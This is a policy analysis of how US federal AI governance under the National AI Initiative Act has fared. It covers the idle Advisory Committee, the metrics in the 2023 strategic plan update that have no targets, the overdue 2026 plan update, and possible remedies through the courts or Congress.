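The Initiative Office supports both committees, so it is the natural channel between them. But the review process has two weaknesses even if everyone fulfills their duties. The Interagency Committee chooses the measures outsiders use to judge its work, and it must consider their advice but need not reply or explain why it rejected it.

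GAO dates the Advisory Committee's establishment to April 2022, three months after the committee's first report was due. Commerce appointed 27 members, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. The first report came out in 2023, with 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions (NAIAC, 2024). The advisers evidently thought that the Initiative Office, which was meant to receive their advice, was too weak. Among other actions, their report recommended funding the office so that it could fully carry out its mission and filling vacant AI leadership posts in the Executive Office of the President.

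Much of the committee's later work was about AI policy in general. Its publications listed in NAIAC (2025) include papers on federal procurement, emerging economies, workers, and AI in science and medicine. These papers fall within the committee's thirteen subjects, but they do not review the Initiative against its metrics, which the loop depends on.

The Advisory Committee's last known meeting was an hour-long video call on 28 January 2025, eight days after President Trump returned to office. NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Draft Agenda* (2025) set aside 50 minutes for members to discuss and vote on a report to the new administration. According to Akin's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), they voted for the draft, which covered ten priorities and was partly meant to start a dialogue with the administration's AI leaders.

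The Advisory Committee should meet at least twice a year under NIST's September 2024 *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*. The charter provides for 9 to 35 members and estimates the cost at about $750,000 a year plus two full-time staff. It assigns the support work to NIST, although the Act gives that task to the Initiative Office.

Akin (2025) reported that NIST was seeking nominations for new members in August or September 2025, so Commerce had not formally abandoned the committee. But in July 2026 NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, the committee's official web page, listed no upcoming meetings. The page no longer named the members, and readers had to email NIST for a list. According to the page, members might also be asked for advice on the AI Action Plan, which would extend their work beyond the Initiative.

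Other federal advisory committees have also gone quiet. The Trump administration has ended or suspended more than 100 of them, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026). This committee is harder to abolish than most, because the Act requires Commerce to have it and exempts it from the rule that closes advisory committees automatically unless an agency renews them. The Secretary can still leave it idle, since the Act sets no minimum number of meetings and the charter lets the Secretary replace members at will.

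The committee may be behind on its reports, depending on which ones count under the Act. If only the 2023 report counts, the next was due in 2026. The January 2025 report would move that deadline to 2028, provided it was submitted to the President and Congress as the Act requires.

While the Advisory Committee is idle, the Interagency Committee can still consider that committee's old recommendations and seek views from universities, states and industry, but it has no new outside review of the Initiative. In October 2026, the White House's AI task force turned to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, rather than the Advisory Committee, for a study of AI risks.

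## The strategic plan and its three-year updates

The strategic plan is the Interagency Committee's most substantial duty, and both the joint budget and the Advisory Committee's reviews depend on it. The committee published its only plan under the Act in May 2023, almost five months late. It had to update the plan by May 2026 at the latest and does not appear to have done so.

### What section 5103(d)(2) requires

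Under section 5103(d)(2), in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the committee had two years from 1 January 2021 to "develop a strategic plan for artificial intelligence". It must update the plan at least every three years. The plan has to set goals, priorities and metrics for how agencies will do seven things:

1. Decide which areas of AI research, development and demonstration need federal leadership and money, and rank them.
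2. Support long-term funding for AI research and education that crosses disciplines.
3. Support work on the ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security and bias issues that AI raises, and on its other effects on society.
4. Provide researchers with datasets that are well organized, secure and representative and that protect privacy, or help them get such datasets.
5. Provide the computing, networks and data facilities that AI research needs, or help researchers get them.
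6. Support and coordinate federal AI education and workforce training.
7. Support and coordinate the network of AI research institutes.

Because the plan must include metrics, it has to offer some way of evaluating what agencies do, as well as list worthwhile research topics. But the Act does not define a metric or require targets. It also doesn't require the committee to publish the plan or send it to Congress, though the committee must send Congress the annual spending report.

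### The plans of 2016 and 2019

The government was already writing such plans before the Act. It issued the first in 2016, with seven strategies for federal AI research. The 2019 update, which the Select Committee oversaw, kept those seven and added an eighth on partnerships with the private sector.

The two documents came out three years apart. Congress put the same interval in the Act, which made the updates mandatory and added a requirement for metrics.

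### The 2023 update

OSTP began work on the next edition in February 2022, eleven months before the deadline, by asking for public comments. It received just over 60 responses. Many supported the earlier plans' approach, and most raised either AI's ethical, legal and social effects or its safety and security. The new edition came out on 23 May 2023, 142 days after the deadline, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), part of a list of the program's AI publications.

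The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) is a report by the Select Committee. It names Arati Prabhakar, then OSTP Director, as the committee's chair and officials from Commerce, NSF and Energy as "rotating co-chairs". It also cites section 5103(d)(2) as the basis for its metrics. This is the clearest evidence that the Biden administration kept the Select Committee as the Interagency Committee.

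A team of 27 officials wrote the text. Ten came from NIST, and others came from agencies that had no seat on the committee in 2018, including NASA and the departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. Their plan has nine strategies:

1. Make long-term investments in fundamental and responsible AI research.
2. Develop better ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal effects of AI.
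4. Make AI systems safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing AI.
6. Measure and evaluate AI systems with standards and benchmarks.
7. Learn more about the workforce that AI research needs.
8. Expand partnerships between the public and private sectors.
9. Set up a coordinated approach to international cooperation on AI research.

Only the ninth strategy was new, and it goes beyond the seven matters in the Act. The older strategies gained material on generative AI, such as the need to reduce fabricated output and explain how large models work. The section on safety lists "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence among the long-term risks that need more research.

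The table compares the seven matters with the strategies that cover them and the metrics the plan proposes.

| Matter in the Act | Where the 2023 update covers it | Proposed metric |
|---|---|---|
| Areas needing federal leadership | Mainly strategy 1 | Spending on AI research and development |
| Long-term, interdisciplinary funding | Strategies 1 and 8 | Number of programs run by several agencies |
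| Ethical, safety and other societal issues | Mainly strategies 3 and 4 | None |
| Datasets | Strategy 5 | Number of datasets in a national AI research resource |
| Computing and facilities | Strategy 5 | Spending on that resource, its users, and the number of federal AI testbeds |
| Education and workforce training | Strategy 7 | Spending, and the number of scholarships, fellowships and traineeships |
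| AI research institutes | Briefly, in strategies 7 and 8 | None |

The plan at least touches on all seven matters. It is thinnest on the institutes, which have no section of their own. Strategy 8 describes continued support for them as "key" to research partnerships but gives no plan for coordinating the network.

The plan is also weak on priorities. It divides the nine strategies into 47 lines of work, and the executive summary does not rank them. An agency with a shrinking budget could justify almost any AI project under one of them, but the plan would give it little help in deciding which projects to cut.

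### Metrics without targets

The metrics take up one page at the end of the 2023 update, which describes them as "proposed" and "an initial set". None has a starting value, a target or a date. Most measure what the government puts in, such as money and programs, rather than what the research achieves. The plan proposes no measure for safety or ethics, the subjects that most of the public comments raised.

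The annual budget supplement reports AI research spending, and the President's request for 2026 was a third below the previous year's estimate. But the plan sets no target, so it gives no basis for judging whether the request was enough.

Three of the metrics depend on the national AI research resource, which was still a proposal in May 2023, so they could not yet be measured. NSF has since run a pilot and reports that it has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Those figures provide a value for the metric on users, though again the plan includes nothing to compare it with.

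The 2023 update said the metrics would appear in the government's future progress reports on AI research, published every three years. The next one, NITRD's *2020–2024 Progress Report*, came out in July 2024. NITRD's description of the report mentions "current trends and examples" of federal investment but not the metrics.

The metrics therefore work as a list of things to count, and on a generous reading they satisfy the Act. They are much less useful for judging whether agencies are doing well, which is what the Advisory Committee needs them for.

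### When the next update was due

The Act requires an update at least every three years but does not specify when the three years begin. The next update was due by 1 January 2026 if the period runs from the first deadline, 1 January 2023, or by 23 May 2026 if it runs from the publication of the 2023 update.

The later date seems the more natural reading, since a plan's age normally runs from its completion. But under that reading, a committee that misses one deadline gets extra time before the next. By 5 December 2026 both dates had passed, the earlier by eleven months and the later by more than six.

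Arguably, the 2019 update had already met the first deadline, since the Act set only a latest date for the plan and did not plainly exclude an earlier one. If the committee adopted the 2019 update when the Act took effect, and the three years ran from then, the first revision was not due until January 2024 and the May 2023 edition was early. That edition's title, "2023 Update", fits this argument.

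The argument is weak. The Act requires the Interagency Committee to "develop" a plan, and in 2019 neither the committee nor the Initiative that the plan must guide existed. The 2019 edition probably also lacked the metrics the Act requires, since the 2023 edition describes its own metrics as an initial set. Even if the argument were sound, it would excuse only the first delay, because the three years after the 2023 update still ended in May 2026.

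### The search for a replacement

The Trump administration began work on a new plan a year before the next update was due. On 29 April 2025, NITRD's coordination office asked the public, on OSTP's behalf, how to rewrite the previous administration's plan to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. According to NITRD's *Request for Information* (2025), the new plan was to focus over the next three to five years on research that only the federal government is well placed to do. It was also to promote economic and national security and "human flourishing".

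The comment period closed on 29 May 2025, and NITRD published 333 comments, more than five times as many as OSTP had received in 2022. OSTP also planned to draw on about 10,000 comments it had received on a separate document, the AI Action Plan.

The request's stated aims do not include ethics, bias or the environment, which were prominent in the 2023 update. The administration can give these subjects less space, but it cannot properly leave them out, because the Act requires the plan to cover them and only Congress can shorten the Act's list of seven requirements.

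The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, proposed that OSTP lead work on a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan and publish it. According to the American Institute of Physics, the priorities it suggested included theoretical and experimental research to make AI more capable, and fundamental advances in controlling AI systems, making them robust and understanding how they work.

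The new plan does not seem to have come out. In late June 2026, NITRD's list of AI publications had nothing newer than June 2025. In late November, OSTP's *Science* page of main documents listed six policy memoranda and a report on American science, but no AI research plan. The office's latest news releases on the White House site didn't include one in early December either.

The lists on both OSTP pages omit a national security technology strategy that the office published in August 2026, so they could have missed an AI plan too. But press coverage also suggests that OSTP had not published one. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, reported on 20 August that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan, probably meaning this one.

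OSTP published the 2023 update less than 16 months after requesting comments, but more than 19 months have passed since its 2025 request without a new update. Lack of interest in AI can hardly be the reason, since the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, found that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed or partly carried out 61 of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations. The administration had made the most progress on recommendations that, like the requirement to update the strategic plan, an agency could satisfy by issuing a document.

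### Whether the AI Action Plan could count

The administration could argue that the AI Action Plan is the missing update. It came out within three years of the 2023 update, so it would have met the deadline ten months early. The next update would then be due in July 2028.

The Action Plan addresses much of what the seven matters cover, including research priorities, shared computing and data for researchers, and preparing workers for AI. It also extends well beyond research, to power supplies, data centers, exports and diplomacy. That would not disqualify it, because the Act does not forbid the committee from covering other subjects.

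The Action Plan's authorship is a bigger problem. The Act makes the Interagency Committee responsible for the strategic plan. *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, attributes the Action Plan to OSTP Director Michael Kratsios; David Sacks, the President's AI and crypto adviser; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. Kratsios co-chairs the committee, but that does not make a document he wrote with two other officials the committee's work. The committee could perhaps fix this by formally adopting the Action Plan, though there is no sign that it has.

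The Action Plan also lacks the metrics the Act requires. It recommends actions and identifies agencies to carry them out, but sets no measures for evaluating the results. The Wilson Center therefore had to devise its own categories to judge progress. It found plenty of guidance, announcements and requests for information, but much less evidence that the actions had trained workers or brought new infrastructure into use.

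The strongest evidence against counting the Action Plan is that it recommends a new research plan, which would have been unnecessary if it were meant to be one itself. The Action Plan also carried out an executive order from January 2025, not the Act. When OSTP writes a document to satisfy a statute, it can say so plainly. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) identifies on its first page of text the section of the CHIPS and Science Act that required it.

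The administration's yearly memos on research priorities are not good substitutes for an updated plan either. The memo for fiscal year 2027, which Kratsios and OMB Director Russell Vought sent to agency heads in September 2025, put AI and quantum computing at the top, as Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported. Such memos give agencies more recent guidance than the 2023 update, but each covers a single budget year and comes from two directors rather than the committee.

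### After a missed deadline

Section 5103 provides no penalty for a late plan. Missing the deadline does not stop agencies from spending money on AI research or cancel the old plan, so the 2023 update remains the latest one even though the administration wants to replace it. Because the Act does not require publication, the committee could have finished an update and kept it private. If it has not finished one, it has been in breach since at least May 2026.

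The administration has made major decisions in the meantime. On 22 July 2026 it announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, its program to use AI in science. The latest plan cites BERT and GPT-4 as examples of large language models, but by the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department's AI testing center was publishing evaluations of much newer systems, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Agencies can manage without a current plan, but they then have no shared public goals against which Congress can compare their spending.

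A lawsuit might force the committee to act. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan* (2007), a federal court in California ordered the Bush administration to produce an overdue climate research plan. A 1990 law requires the government to revise that plan at least every three years and to publish a summary of the proposed plan for comment. Plaintiffs suing over the AI plan would first have to show that the delay had harmed them. They would probably have a harder case under section 5103, since it gives the public no right to see the plan or comment on it.

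Congress can act more directly. The annual appropriations act for commerce, justice and science funds OSTP (House Science Committee, 2026), so lawmakers could use that act to set a new deadline for the plan or withhold funds until it arrives. They can also question Kratsios at hearings.

If Congress reauthorizes the Act, it could require the committee to publish the plan, set a fixed date for each update, and give every metric a baseline and a target. The CHIPS and Science Act requires the OSTP Director, not a committee, to submit the security technology strategy. A similar clause in section 5103 would make one official answerable to Congress for a late AI plan.
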